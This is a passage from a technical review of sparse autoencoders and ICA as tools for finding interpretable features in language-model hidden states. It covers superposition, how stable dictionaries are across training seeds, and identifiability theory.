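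If each feature is active with probability p, dropping one of them gives a mean squared error of p/3 − p²/4, because the bias can still predict its mean. Sharing gives an error of p²/3. When both features are always active, dropping one is better, with an error of 0.083 against 0.333. When each is active 10% of the time, sharing is better by a factor of about nine, with an error of 0.003 against 0.031. The two errors are equal at p = 4/7, or about 57%. Elhage and colleagues calculated the same tradeoff for features of unequal importance, trained ten networks at each setting, and found that the networks switch abruptly from one arrangement to another.

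With five features of decreasing importance in two dimensions, the trained networks went through three arrangements:

- With dense features, the two most important ones got perpendicular directions, and the network ignored the others.
- At 80% sparsity, four features formed two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions.
- At 90% sparsity, all five formed a pentagon.

A rotation fully solves only the first arrangement, but it nearly solves the second. After a suitable rotation, the two coordinates are x₁ − x₂ and x₃ − x₄, which ICA can find because they are independent and non-Gaussian. The positive and negative ends of each axis then represent different features, which is a reason to interpret them separately when applying ICA. Musil and Mareček found that most components of word vectors are meaningful at only one end, which suggests that such pairs are uncommon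 in word vectors.

No rotation can separate the five features in the pentagon. Their directions are 72 degrees apart, and a readout in the plane can be perpendicular to at most one of them, so every linear readout responds to at least four features. Separating them takes five readouts and a nonlinearity. If the directions have unit length, an active feature of strength 1 adds 0.31 to the readings of its two neighbours. The network can remove this interference with a negative bias, but the bias also lowers the correct reading.

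Elhage and colleagues caution that it is "very unclear" what carries over to real networks. In the experiments above, the inputs were sparse and independent by design, and the networks only had to reconstruct them. Elhage and colleagues also showed that small networks can compute absolute values in superposition, but that is still a very simple task. The experiments show that superposition is useful when features are sparse, but not how many features a language model has.

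### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder learns the dictionary and a quick way of computing codes at the same time. In its usual form it handles a hidden state h in four steps:

1. Subtract a learned offset a, which plays the part of the mean.
2. Multiply by the encoder matrix E, which has one row per atom, and add a bias for each atom.
3. Apply ReLU. The result is the code z.
4. Multiply each atom by its entry in the code, add the results together and restore the offset.

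In symbols,

z = ReLU(E(h − a) + b)

ĥ = Dz + a

where the columns of D are the atoms. Training adjusts all of these weights by gradient descent to minimise

|h − ĥ|² + α(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first part is the reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty. The atoms have fixed length, for the same reason as in the original sparse coding method.

A popular variant replaces ReLU with TopK, which keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. This fixes the number of active atoms in advance, so the loss needs no sparsity penalty. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) applies this variant to a transformer trained on neural data.

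The loss is almost the same as the one Olshausen and Field used, with non-negative codes, but the autoencoder finds the code differently. Sparse coding solves a new optimisation problem for every input, in which active atoms suppress others that would account for the same part of the input. The autoencoder computes every entry of the code in one pass, without using the values of the other entries.

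For example, with the three atoms at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, the point with code (2, 1, 0) has inner products of 1.5, 0 and −1.5 with the atoms. An encoder that applies a ReLU to these inner products returns (1.5, 0, 0), so it misses the second atom. Changing the encoder's weights cannot fix this. In the correct non-negative codes, the second atom is inactive only in the 120-degree sector between the other two, but a ReLU unit is inactive on a whole half-plane unless it is always on or always off. A sparse autoencoder can therefore give wrong codes even with a perfect dictionary.

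Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, accepted this weakness for two reasons. They had tried several classic dictionary learning methods, but the autoencoder scaled more easily to billions of hidden states. They also worried that iterative methods might be too strong and recover features that the network itself cannot. An autoencoder has about the same power as the network's next layer, which also starts with a matrix and a simple nonlinearity. This argument is good for the next layer but weaker for a deep network, which has many more layers to disentangle a hidden state.

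### The comparison with ICA in 2023

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) reported the most influential comparison favoring sparse autoencoders over ICA. It appeared at ICLR 2024 with Robert Huben as first author. The experiments mainly used the residual streams of Pythia-70M (512 dimensions) and Pythia-410M (1,024 dimensions). The autoencoders had tied weights, so they used the same atom to read and write each feature.

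To score thousands of directions, they used an automated procedure that OpenAI researchers had developed for neurons. For each direction it works as follows:

1. Record how active the direction is on every token of 50,000 text fragments, each 64 tokens long.
2. Show GPT-4 five of the 20 fragments with the highest activity, and ask for a description of what activates the direction.
3. Give the description to GPT-3.5, and ask it to predict the activity on ten new fragments, five with high activity and five random ones.
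4. Correlate the predictions with the real activity. This correlation is the score.

The first five atoms of one dictionary illustrate the range of scores. GPT-4 described one atom as the letter W and words that begin with it, and that description scored 0.55. A description of another atom as legal terms and case references scored 0.19. The description "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which is worse than an uninformative description would score.

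Cunningham and colleagues then averaged the score over 150 directions for each method in each layer of the residual stream. They compared an autoencoder that had twice as many atoms as dimensions with ICA, PCA, random directions and the raw coordinates. The autoencoder scored far higher than the alternatives in the early layers, but by layer 4 it scored about the same as ICA, and in the last layer it had hardly any advantage. ICA was the best of the alternatives. The raw coordinates were no easier to interpret than random directions, so the outliers that Adam produces along the coordinate axes evidently do not make those axes meaningful.

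When they scored the descriptions on random fragments only, every score dropped, but the autoencoder kept its lead, especially in the early layers.

For their ICA baseline, Cunningham and colleagues used the FastICA implementation in scikit-learn, a general-purpose software library. They found it slow to converge, so they fitted it to about 4 million hidden states, while the autoencoders typically had between 5 and 50 million. The smaller sample handicapped ICA less than the difference in size suggests. Four million is 15 times the square of 512, so by the earlier rule of thumb a single extreme sample would add only about 0.07 to the kurtosis, too little to create a false component. More data would have helped ICA mainly with very rare features. Researchers did not improve on this fit until 2026.

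Cunningham and colleagues also trained dictionaries with fewer atoms than dimensions, and these scored about as well as the large ones. The autoencoder's higher average therefore does not come from having extra atoms to represent features in superposition, even though ICA can return at most 512 directions here. Extra atoms improve the reconstruction but leave the average score about the same, because each additional atom is about as easy to interpret as the others.

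A better explanation may be that ICA returns a full set of components, including some for whatever part of the hidden state is nearly Gaussian, where the choice of axes is arbitrary. An autoencoder can leave that part as reconstruction error. Averaging over 150 components would then make ICA look worse because of directions that an autoencoder can omit. If this is right, comparing only the most non-Gaussian components with the atoms would narrow the gap.

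Replacing the layer 2 hidden states of Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's reconstructions raised perplexity from 25 to 40, so the reconstructions left out information that mattered to the model. A complete set of ICA components loses no information, because the transform is invertible.

Cunningham and colleagues also checked whether atoms with heavier tails are more interpretable, as the use of ICA assumes, and found only a weak relationship. The correlation between an atom's kurtosis and its interpretability score is 0.15 in their table and 0.24 in their text, so kurtosis accounts for at most 6% of the variation in the score. Heavy tails can therefore help choose which directions to examine, but they are not enough to conclude that a direction is interpretable.

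The sparsity penalty also had no natural value. As it grew, the codes became steadily sparser and the reconstruction steadily worse, with no bend in the curve to indicate the right number of active features. Cunningham and colleagues took this as some evidence that there is no single correct sparse decomposition.

"Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models" includes a causal test on sentences in which a model must identify who receives something, such as "Alice gave a snack to". The researchers changed a name in the sentence and copied feature activity from the changed version into the original, one feature at a time, until the model's answer changed to match. Changing the answer took fewer dictionary features than principal components, and smaller changes to the hidden state. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, which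 is good evidence that sparsity helps to isolate what the model uses. The test did not include ICA.

### Dictionaries for a 512-neuron layer

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic studied a one-layer transformer whose multilayer perceptron had 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion of its hidden states, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms (1 to 256 times the number of neurons). They mostly analyzed a dictionary of 4,096 atoms.

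Many of the features did not align with individual neurons, even though these neurons use a ReLU, which privileges their basis and makes such alignment possible. For example, one neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

Their most detailed example is an atom for Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training tokens were in Arabic script, but they made up 81% of the tokens that activated the atom and 98% of those that activated it strongly. At the lowest levels of activity, the share was only 25%. The atom also missed some Arabic tokens, such as the prefix "al-", which activated a different atom.

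Bricken and colleagues found no neuron like this atom. The atom's direction has sizeable weights on 27 neurons, and the neuron most correlated with it responds to several non-English languages. They also searched each neuron's 20 strongest examples for Arabic script and found it in one example across all the neurons.

They recognised that none of this proves that the network uses the feature. The autoencoder is trained only on hidden states, so its atoms could reflect patterns in the text that the network carries but does not use. When they removed the atom's contribution during a run, the model gave tokens in Arabic script lower probability. This is independent evidence that the network uses the feature, because the autoencoder was not trained on the model's predictions. However, they chose their detailed examples for being easy to check, and they did not run ICA on the layer. A direction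 this sparse would have a very high kurtosis, so ICA might have found it too.

Bricken and colleagues had also tried to avoid the problem by training networks with sparse hidden states, in some cases with only one neuron active at a time. This removed superposition, but the neurons still responded to several unrelated things. They explain why with an example network that has one on-or-off neuron and four equally common features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron responds to one feature, the network predicts that feature's token perfectly and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron responds to two features, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or 0.69. Sparse activity therefore does not guarantee that a neuron represents a single feature, even without superposition.

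### Features in networks that have learned nothing

A network with random weights can serve as a control for patterns in the text. It has learned nothing, so a measure of learned features should be low on it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on random versions of the same models. Each dictionary had 64 times as many atoms as the hidden state had dimensions, and each code had 32 active atoms.

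They scored 100 atoms per dictionary with a newer test, in which a language model describes an atom and then judges whether the marked tokens in a text fit the description. They also measured how widely each atom's activity spread over different tokens.

| Network | Interpretability score | Spread of an atom's activity over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | High | Grows in later layers |
| All weights random | Close to the trained network | Stays low |
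| All weights random except the embeddings | Close to the trained network | Stays low |
| Trained, but with fresh random noise in place of every embedding | Much lower | High throughout |

The networks with random weights scored far closer to the trained ones than to the noise control. Heap and colleagues also trained the autoencoders for two of the models on ten times as much data and found the same pattern.

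The linear model of hidden states explains how this can happen. Suppose that the input to a layer is h = Fz, with a sparse code z. If the layer multiplies it by a random matrix W, the result is

Wh = (WF)z

Since only the dictionary has changed, sparse coding can recover from the output whatever was sparse in the input. In a language model, token identity is already sparse because any given word is rare. An autoencoder can learn an atom for a token as long as the token has roughly the same vector each time it occurs. Replacing the embeddings with fresh noise at each occurrence removes this regularity, which is why the last network in the table scored so badly.

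In the random networks, one atom responded to the word "trainers", whether it meant shoes or instructors, and another to "Stark", in both "Starkville" and "Tony Stark". An atom from layer 8 of the trained network responded to phrases about economic development, and was active on both "Authority" and "Development". Only the trained network had atoms that were active on many different tokens and still easy to describe.

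Random layers may also create sparsity. Heap and colleagues passed Gaussian noise through a small random network with a ReLU, and an autoencoder could encode the output almost as sparsely as when the input was built from sparse features. A sparse code that reconstructs hidden states well is therefore weak evidence that the network represents sparse features, and even weaker evidence that it learned them.

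Heap and colleagues first concluded that sparse autoencoders may offer limited insight into what a network computes. In a later version they limited this conclusion to the scores, and said they do not claim that autoencoders find nothing in trained networks beyond what they find in random ones. Their evidence supports only the narrower conclusion, which does not affect the causal results of 2023, because a random network makes no sensible predictions for an atom to influence.

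The autoencoder's lead over ICA was largest in the early layers, where features tend to be tied to single tokens, and disappeared in the later layers, where features are more abstract. Part of that lead may have come from being better at isolating individual words, which complicates the comparison. Cunningham and colleagues did find atoms for apostrophes, full stops and the word "the", but they also found separate, context-dependent atoms for the apostrophes in "I'll" and "don't".

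### Whether the atoms help to classify text

If atoms match the concepts that a model uses, they should make those concepts easier to detect. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 yes-or-no questions about text, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a place is in Manhattan. For each question they trained probes, small classifiers that predict the answer from a hidden state of the language model Gemma 2 9B.

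The autoencoder probe encodes the hidden state, picks the atoms (usually 16 or 128) whose average activity differs most between the two answers, and fits a logistic regression to them. The alternatives, which include an ordinary logistic regression and a small neural network, use the hidden state directly.

This comparison is a fair test of the choice of axes. The code is computed from the hidden state, so it contains no extra information. The ordinary regression penalises the squared length of its weights, which a rotation preserves, so rotating the coordinates would not change its performance. The autoencoder probe can do better only if its atoms are better axes for the question. If a single atom matches the right concept, a handful of examples should be enough.

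Kantamneni and colleagues imitated a researcher who tries every method, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and then measures it on new data. They asked whether adding autoencoder probes to the options improved the final result. With plentiful data, the researcher would have picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 questions, and the average result would have become slightly worse. They then made the task harder in ways that ought to favour good axes:

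| Difficulty | Range or size of the test | Effect of using the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Few training examples | From 2 to 1,024 | No meaningful improvement |
| Unbalanced answers | From 5% to 95% positive | No meaningful improvement |
| Wrong labels | Up to 50% of training labels flipped | No meaningful improvement |
| Test texts of a different kind, such as another language | 8 questions | Often worse than ordinary logistic regression |

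In some of its failures on unfamiliar text, the probe had relied on irrelevant atoms. To detect the phrase "living room", for example, it used eight atoms, including one for living rooms and one for materials used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant atom raised the score on unfamiliar text by 0.024, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This mistake was visible because the atoms were easy to interpret. But when Kantamneni and colleagues looked for other benefits of this kind, such as spotting mislabelled data, simple methods without an autoencoder did about as well.

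The probes also worked better with dictionaries that had more active atoms per token, so Kantamneni and colleagues used the least sparse dictionary available at each size. Sparser codes evidently discard information that matters for these questions. In contrast, ICA's axes slightly improved a classifier on the microscope images of cells.

A probe on the atoms may do poorly because the dictionary lacks the concept or because the reconstruction error contains it, so a poor result does not prove that the atoms are meaningless. Kantamneni and colleagues also leave open other uses for the autoencoders. They cite work in which autoencoder features helped remove bias from a classifier, but also a study in which neurons separated geographic facts better than atoms did.

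The most careful evidence in favour comes from a task where researchers already knew what the model computes. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) used the same kind of sentence about giving and receiving with GPT-2 Small. They first posted the work in 2024, so it is not a reply to the probing results. Nanda is an author of both papers. They used the known answers to build a reference dictionary. For example, the vector for "the recipient is Mary" is the average hidden state over sentences where that is true, minus the average over all sentences. Subtracting this vector and adding the one for another name should change the model's answer.

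Autoencoders had to match the reference dictionary without being told which names mattered. Some newer variants, trained on sentences from the task itself, changed the names about as effectively. Sparsity can therefore lead to directions that a model uses. This test is a favourable case, though, because ordinary text contains far more features than the task's sentences.

Makelov and colleagues also found that the autoencoders tended to split what looks like one concept into many atoms, which may be one reason why a probe with a few atoms does poorly. The sparsity penalty can favour this splitting for the same reason that it favoured merging "dog" with "animal". A single atom for "John as the first name" gives a sparser code than separate atoms for "John" and "first name in the sentence".

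## Whether sparse dictionaries trained twice agree, 2025 to 2026

If an autoencoder can split one concept into several atoms, the split may depend on its random initial weights. Researchers test this by training two autoencoders on the same hidden states with different seeds and comparing their dictionaries. Unlike separately trained language models, these dictionaries describe the same space, so their atoms should match without rotation.

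### What agreement can establish

Suppose a language model has only one list of features. A method that always finds this list, whatever its random start, must return the same atoms on every run, apart from their order and scale. If two runs differ in any other way, at least one has not found exactly this list.

Two dictionaries can agree and still be wrong, because both runs can make the same mistake, such as merging "dog" with "animal". They can also agree because they started from the same random atoms. Paulo and Belrose (2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*) learned from DeepMind's interpretability team that it had used one seed for every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models. They think the shared seed probably helped other researchers match atoms between neighbouring layers in this collection. A shared seed could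 also explain McCann's matching atoms.

Barez and colleagues therefore recommend reporting stability across seeds together with tests of what each feature does. Removing the feature should remove the concept from the model's responses, activating it alone should produce the concept, and neither intervention should affect other concepts.

A dictionary that is too large can recover the true features without close agreement between runs. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trained dictionaries of 160 atoms on artificial data built from 80 known features. The best-matching atoms had an average cosine of 0.95 with the true features, but the average cosine between two runs' atoms was only 0.77. Song and colleagues explain that several atoms can match one feature about equally well, so different runs learn different sets. The first average also covers only the best 80 atoms, while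 the second covers all 160, so a dictionary can contain every true feature and still score poorly on agreement because its surplus atoms vary between runs.

### Two estimates of how much seeds agree

Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders, each with 32,768 atoms, on the output of one multilayer perceptron in Pythia-160M. All nine processed the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their seed.

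The Hungarian algorithm paired the atoms of two dictionaries one-to-one to maximize their average cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. An atom counted as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. By this rule, two runs shared 42% of their atoms. For dictionaries of 131,072 atoms trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

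The share of unmatched atoms fell as more runs were compared, but it seemed to be levelling off above zero. With all nine dictionaries, about 35% of the atoms in a given one had no match in the other eight. Some of these atoms were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its assigned partner in another run had a cosine of only 0.10 with it and responded to fragments of longer words. One run can therefore miss an interpretable feature that another finds. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition", not a complete list of what the model uses.

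Song and colleagues were more optimistic. They trained autoencoders with 16,384 atoms on the residual stream of Pythia-160M, using 500 million tokens, and measured the average absolute cosine similarity between decoder atoms after the best one-to-one pairing. TopK autoencoders reached 0.80.

Agreement depended strongly on how often an atom was active:

| Activations per million tokens | Number of atoms | Average cosine with partner |
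|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,000 | 33 | 0.96 |

Paired atoms with a high cosine also tended to have similar interpretations. A language model rated how closely the descriptions of paired atoms agreed, on a scale from 1 to 10. The average rating was 8.3 for pairs with a cosine above 0.58, which were 83% of all pairs, and 1.7 for pairs with a cosine below 0.11.

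### Why the estimates differ

The two figures measure different things, so an average cosine of 0.80 does not mean that 80% of the atoms match. Song and colleagues' average includes atoms that narrowly miss the 0.7 threshold, while Paulo and Belrose count those atoms as unmatched. Paulo and Belrose also require the encoder directions to match.

The rule probably does not explain the whole difference. In Paulo and Belrose's comparison, atoms with the same partner in both pairings had an average similarity of 0.72, and the rest averaged 0.33. The overall average was therefore below 0.72, but it may include encoder directions, which Song and colleagues left out.

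Dictionary size is another likely reason for the difference. Paulo and Belrose used twice as many atoms, and in their own tests larger dictionaries agreed less. They also trained on 16 times as many tokens, which should have raised their agreement, since they found that longer training increased it. Song and colleagues chose the settings for each architecture that gave the highest agreement across three runs, so their 0.80 is closer to the best achievable agreement than to what untuned dictionaries would show.

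The two teams disagree about which architecture is more stable. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with ReLU autoencoders that use a sparsity penalty than with TopK, even at equal sparsity. Song and colleagues ranked TopK and a close variant above all the others. In their experiments, the standard ReLU autoencoder had many rarely active atoms, which lowered its average. Applying both rules to the same set of dictionaries would help settle the question.

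### Whether TopK dictionaries should agree in theory

Song and colleagues connect their result to Hillar and Sommer's theorem. They list three properties that training encourages in a TopK autoencoder: every code has at most k active atoms, the reconstruction is exact, and encoding any k-sparse combination of atoms returns the code that produced it. The last property implies the spark condition, so with sufficiently varied data the dictionary is unique except for order and scale.

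However, an ordinary TopK autoencoder with more atoms than dimensions can't have that last property exactly if k is 2 or more. Before TopK selects the largest values, the encoder only applies a matrix and a bias. To return the correct strength of atom 1 whenever atoms 1 and 2 are active in any amounts, the matrix's row for atom 1 must have an inner product of 1 with atom 1 and 0 with atom 2. The same holds for every other pair, so each row must be perpendicular to all the atoms except its own, which is possible only if the atoms are linearly independent. A trained dictionary may still meet the spark condition, but this argument doesn't prove it.

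The theory worked well in a small test with 16 random atoms in eight dimensions, three of them active at a time. TopK recovered the atoms with an average cosine similarity of 0.97, against 0.63 for a standard autoencoder. Two sets of 16 random directions in eight dimensions would score about 0.6, so the standard autoencoder did little better than chance.

Agreement is harder to reach on real hidden states, partly because different sets of atoms can reconstruct them well. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026), Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues compared autoencoders trained on 5 million to 50 million hidden states with a reference trained on 500 million. For Gemma 2 2B, 5 million were enough to bring reconstruction close to the reference's, but only 2% of the atoms matched under a strict rule. With 50 million, 29% matched. These figures measure agreement with a larger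 training run, so they are not directly comparable with the results for different seeds.

Ghosh and colleagues also cite a possible explanation by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that atoms that change with the seed contribute little to reconstruction and cluster in small subspaces that recur across seeds. If so, two runs may recover the same plane but different axes within it, which is the rotation problem on a smaller scale.

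### A stable dictionary can still give unstable codes

A researcher who uses a dictionary to interpret a sentence relies on the code, so the atoms and the code both need to be reproducible. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, who had also helped to distinguish statistical from structural identifiability, built this requirement into a definition. Let D and D′ be the dictionaries from two training runs, and let z(x) and z′(x) be their codes for the same hidden state x. The autoencoder is nearly identifiable if, with unlimited data, some reordering and flipping of signs Π gives

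|z(x) − Πz′(x)| ≤ ε₁ and |D − D′Πᵀ| ≤ ε₂

for small errors ε₁ and ε₂ and almost every x. The definition does not mention true features, so researchers can test it on a real model.

Nelson and colleagues then proved that having the same dictionary does not guarantee the same codes. Their example uses four atoms in a plane, at about 0, 27, 63 and 90 degrees. The point (1, 1) is both the sum of the first and last atoms and 0.75 times the sum of the middle two. Both codes use two atoms and reconstruct the point exactly, so two encoders can choose different codes for it.

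The theorem shows only that such dictionaries exist. In the general version of the proof, where codes have k active atoms, every atom lies in the same k-dimensional subspace. A dictionary like that could not reconstruct hidden states that spread over hundreds of dimensions, so the theorem is not evidence that trained autoencoders have this problem.

The restricted isometry property would rule the problem out, but nobody can check it directly. With 4,096 atoms and 40 active at a time, it covers about 10¹⁷⁰ sets of 80 atoms. Nelson and colleagues require it only for sets that occur in practice, formed by combining the active atoms of two inputs from the data. They call this the approximate restricted isometry property. As a rough measure for a set S of unit-length atoms, they use

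R(S) = (1/|S|) × the sum of (dᵢᵀdⱼ)² over all ordered pairs of different atoms in S

which is zero if the atoms are perpendicular. For 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, the expected value is 79/768, or about 0.10.

Their main theorem is that if two autoencoders satisfy the property and reconstruct the data well, their dictionaries and codes nearly match. The mismatch goes to zero as the reconstruction error does. The theorem also requires atoms to occur in varied combinations. For instance, each atom must sometimes be the only one that two inputs share. This condition fails if "dog" always occurs with "animal". While checking the proof by computer after the paper was accepted, Nelson and colleagues found that their assumption about variety in the strengths was too weak and replaced it.

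### Three changes and their results

The theory suggests three changes to a TopK autoencoder:

1. Keep the k largest values by absolute size, so that codes can be negative. One atom can then represent both ends of a direction, where an ordinary TopK dictionary needs two opposite atoms.
2. Add R(S) to the training loss, to push atoms that are active together closer to perpendicular.
3. Compute the code in five steps instead of one. Each step adds a learned linear function of the previous code to the encoder's output and again keeps the k largest values. This lets active atoms suppress others, much as they do in sparse coding.

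Nelson and colleagues trained each version several times with different seeds. The artificial data had 768 dimensions and 4,096 random true features, whose strengths were negative as often as positive. The real data came from layer 12 of Pythia-160M and also had 768 dimensions. The dictionaries trained on it had 4,096 atoms, with 40 active at a time. In the table below, code overlap is the number of atoms active in both runs divided by the number active in at least one.

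| Version | Code overlap, artificial data | Code overlap, Pythia-160M | Average cosine of atoms, Pythia-160M | Reconstruction error, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.113 | 0.398 | 0.813 | 0.166 |
| Signed codes | 0.487 | 0.631 | 0.873 | 0.177 |
| Signed codes and penalty | 0.487 | 0.526 | 0.858 | 0.179 |
| All three changes | 0.997 | 0.375 | 0.797 | 0.148 |

On the artificial data, the full model was almost perfectly reproducible. Signed codes helped because a dictionary limited to positive strengths would have needed 8,192 atoms to cover both signs. Replacing the one-step encoder with a five-step encoder fixed the remaining problem. Nelson and colleagues had already applied a slower sparse coding algorithm to the signed dictionaries and obtained an overlap of 0.914, which suggests that the problem came from the one-step encoder rather than the dictionaries.

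On Pythia, the full model did slightly worse than the original. With 40 active atoms per run, its overlap of 0.375 means that two runs shared about 22 atoms, compared with 23 for plain TopK and 31 for signed codes alone. The full model had reached an overlap of 0.873 even on a less idealised version of the artificial data, in which the true features formed clusters.

However, overlap gives weak and strong atoms equal weight. The full model reduced the distance between the codes, relative to their length, from TopK's 0.492 to 0.297, and signed codes alone reduced it to 0.212. Much of the disagreement in the full model is therefore probably about weakly active atoms.

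The slower sparse coding algorithm also behaved differently on Pythia, where it reproduced codes from the signed dictionaries less well than the simple encoder did, with an overlap of 0.398 against 0.631. A simple encoder may be more reproducible because it makes similar errors in both runs, while a more flexible one can find several different codes of similar quality. Nelson and colleagues attribute the full model's result to optimisation, but acknowledge that the dictionary may be too small for the data.

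They describe their models as having lower reconstruction error and improved stability, but on Pythia no single version beat TopK on both in all their measures. The more stable codes also did not give better probes for concepts in text, with accuracies between 0.906 and 0.909 for all versions. On hidden states from the vision model DINOv2, the penalty raised the overlap from 0.524 to 0.585, but the five-step encoder lowered it to 0.356.

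### Features that contain other features

Hierarchies are a common reason a dictionary may not match the concepts a researcher expects. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces a small dictionary's single general atom with several more specific ones. In feature absorption, the general atom remains but is inactive on some inputs it should cover. For example, an atom for words that start with L may be inactive on "lion" because a separate atom for "lion" already includes that information.

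The sparsity limit encourages both, just as it encourages merging "dog" with "animal". But Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main reason dictionaries trained from different seeds differ, because longer training, which tends to increase absorption, made their dictionaries more similar.

Hierarchies also violate the assumptions of most uniqueness theorems. These theorems require every combination of features to occur, or at least each feature to occur sometimes without any given other feature, but "dog" never occurs without "animal".

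In October 2026, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argued that larger dictionaries can nevertheless recover both levels. They illustrate this with a family of three features, "pet", "dog" and "cat":

- With one atom for the family, the best choice is close to "pet", with a small part of each child mixed in.
- With two atoms, the best choices are "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat". No atom is then active for the whole family, so "pet" has split.
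- With three atoms, each feature can have its own, and the general feature returns.

They found this pattern among atoms that respond to words starting with "a" in dictionaries for a Google text embedding model. The table gives, for each prefix, the share of inputs that activated the most general "a" atom.

| Atoms in the dictionary | ah | ab | ap | as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
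| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The largest dictionary also had a higher limit on active atoms, 128 per input compared with 32 for the other two. When Peng and colleagues raised the smaller dictionaries' limit to 128, the dip disappeared, so this limit may matter more here than dictionary size.

### A theory of atomic features

The argument for larger dictionaries, as Peng and colleagues begin it, makes a strong assumption about the representations and the atoms. It assumes that every representation is an exact non-negative combination of at most K of M fixed atoms, and that no combination of up to 2K atoms has a norm much smaller than that of its coefficient vector. The second condition is the lower bound in the restricted isometry property.

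Their first theorem says when these atoms are unique. Every set of K atoms must occur together, with strengths varied enough that the codes do not all fall into a finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces. Under these conditions, consider any other dictionary of the same general kind that also reproduces every representation exactly, with m atoms and at most k active at once. It must be the original dictionary in a different order if any of the following holds:

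- it has the same size and sparsity (m = M and k = K)
- it uses fewer active atoms (k < K)
- it has fewer atoms and less than twice as many active at once (m < M and k < 2K)

The theorem implies that no such dictionary exists, since the second and third cases differ from the original in size or sparsity. This considerably extends the result of Hillar and Sommer, who compared dictionaries of the same size and sparsity. For example, describing every input after removing even one atom from the true dictionary requires doubling the maximum number of active atoms.

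The theorem does not prove that such atoms exist. It also requires every combination of K features to occur, and language violates this condition because a text about dogs is also about animals.

The second theorem deals with dictionaries that are too small. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for every atom after the m most common. A dictionary with m atoms and a reconstruction error within a constant factor of the best possible recovers atom i if

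pᵢ ≥ C·T(m)

where C is a constant that does not depend on the dictionary's size. A larger m leaves fewer atoms in the tail, so the dictionary recovers a growing set of the most common features. The theorem requires every feature to occur sometimes without each other feature, and the autoencoder to use the correct number of active atoms.

The guarantee is weak. If frequencies fall as 1/i², a dictionary of 4,096 atoms provably recovers on the order of √4,096, or 64, atoms. If they fall as 1/i, as word frequencies roughly do, the tail remains large until the dictionary contains most of the atoms, and the theorem may guarantee nothing. Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share of the atoms in simulations and suspect that a stronger theorem is possible.

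A third theorem covers hierarchies, but it recovers only when each feature is active, not its exact direction. Suppose that "animal" has direction a and strength s, and "dog" has direction b and strength t. For any number λ,

s·a + t·b = (s + λt)·a + t·(b − λa)

The two sides use the same number of active features and describe the same point, so the data cannot determine the direction of "dog".

The theorem avoids absorption by assuming that the strengths vary and that a child can be stronger than its parent. In the earlier example, "animal" and "dog" both had strength 1, so setting λ to −1 made the coefficient of "animal" zero on every dog token and left one fewer atom active. If s and t vary separately, this cancellation almost never happens, and a negative λ sometimes produces a negative strength, which is not allowed. It is unclear whether features in language vary enough for this, since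 the strength of "animal" may well be nearly the same on every mention of a dog.

### Testing whether common features persist

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, using about 90 million texts. They trained dictionaries of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 atoms, and counted two atoms as a match if the cosine between them was at least 0.7.

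If larger dictionaries add rare features to the common ones, atoms from a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one. Peng and colleagues compared atoms by direction and found that 72.6% of those in the 4,096-atom dictionary for Gemini, and 69.4% for Nemotron, had a match in all five larger dictionaries. When they instead compared atoms by which texts activated them, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%. More common atoms were more likely to persist.

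The theory also predicts that dictionaries trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both. Dictionaries were trained on five sets of text, such as texts based on Wikipedia and texts from other sources, and each pair of dictionaries shared between 26% and 59% of their atoms. The principal components of the same sets matched in at most 15% of cases, with a median of 1%. Some pairs overlapped in their training data because one of the five sets was the full collection.

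These results can be reconciled with the disagreement between seeds, because larger dictionaries add many rare atoms, which agree least in Song and colleagues' data. The share of atoms in common can therefore fall while their number rises. Paulo and Belrose concluded from the falling share that dictionaries diverge as they grow, whereas Peng and colleagues conclude from the persistence of common atoms that scaling is promising.

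But persistence is a form of agreement and has the same weakness. An atom could persist because it reflects a common pattern in text, as the experiments with random networks showed. The tests also used embedding models, which give one vector per text. A language model's residual stream may behave differently, and Peng and colleagues suggest testing it next.

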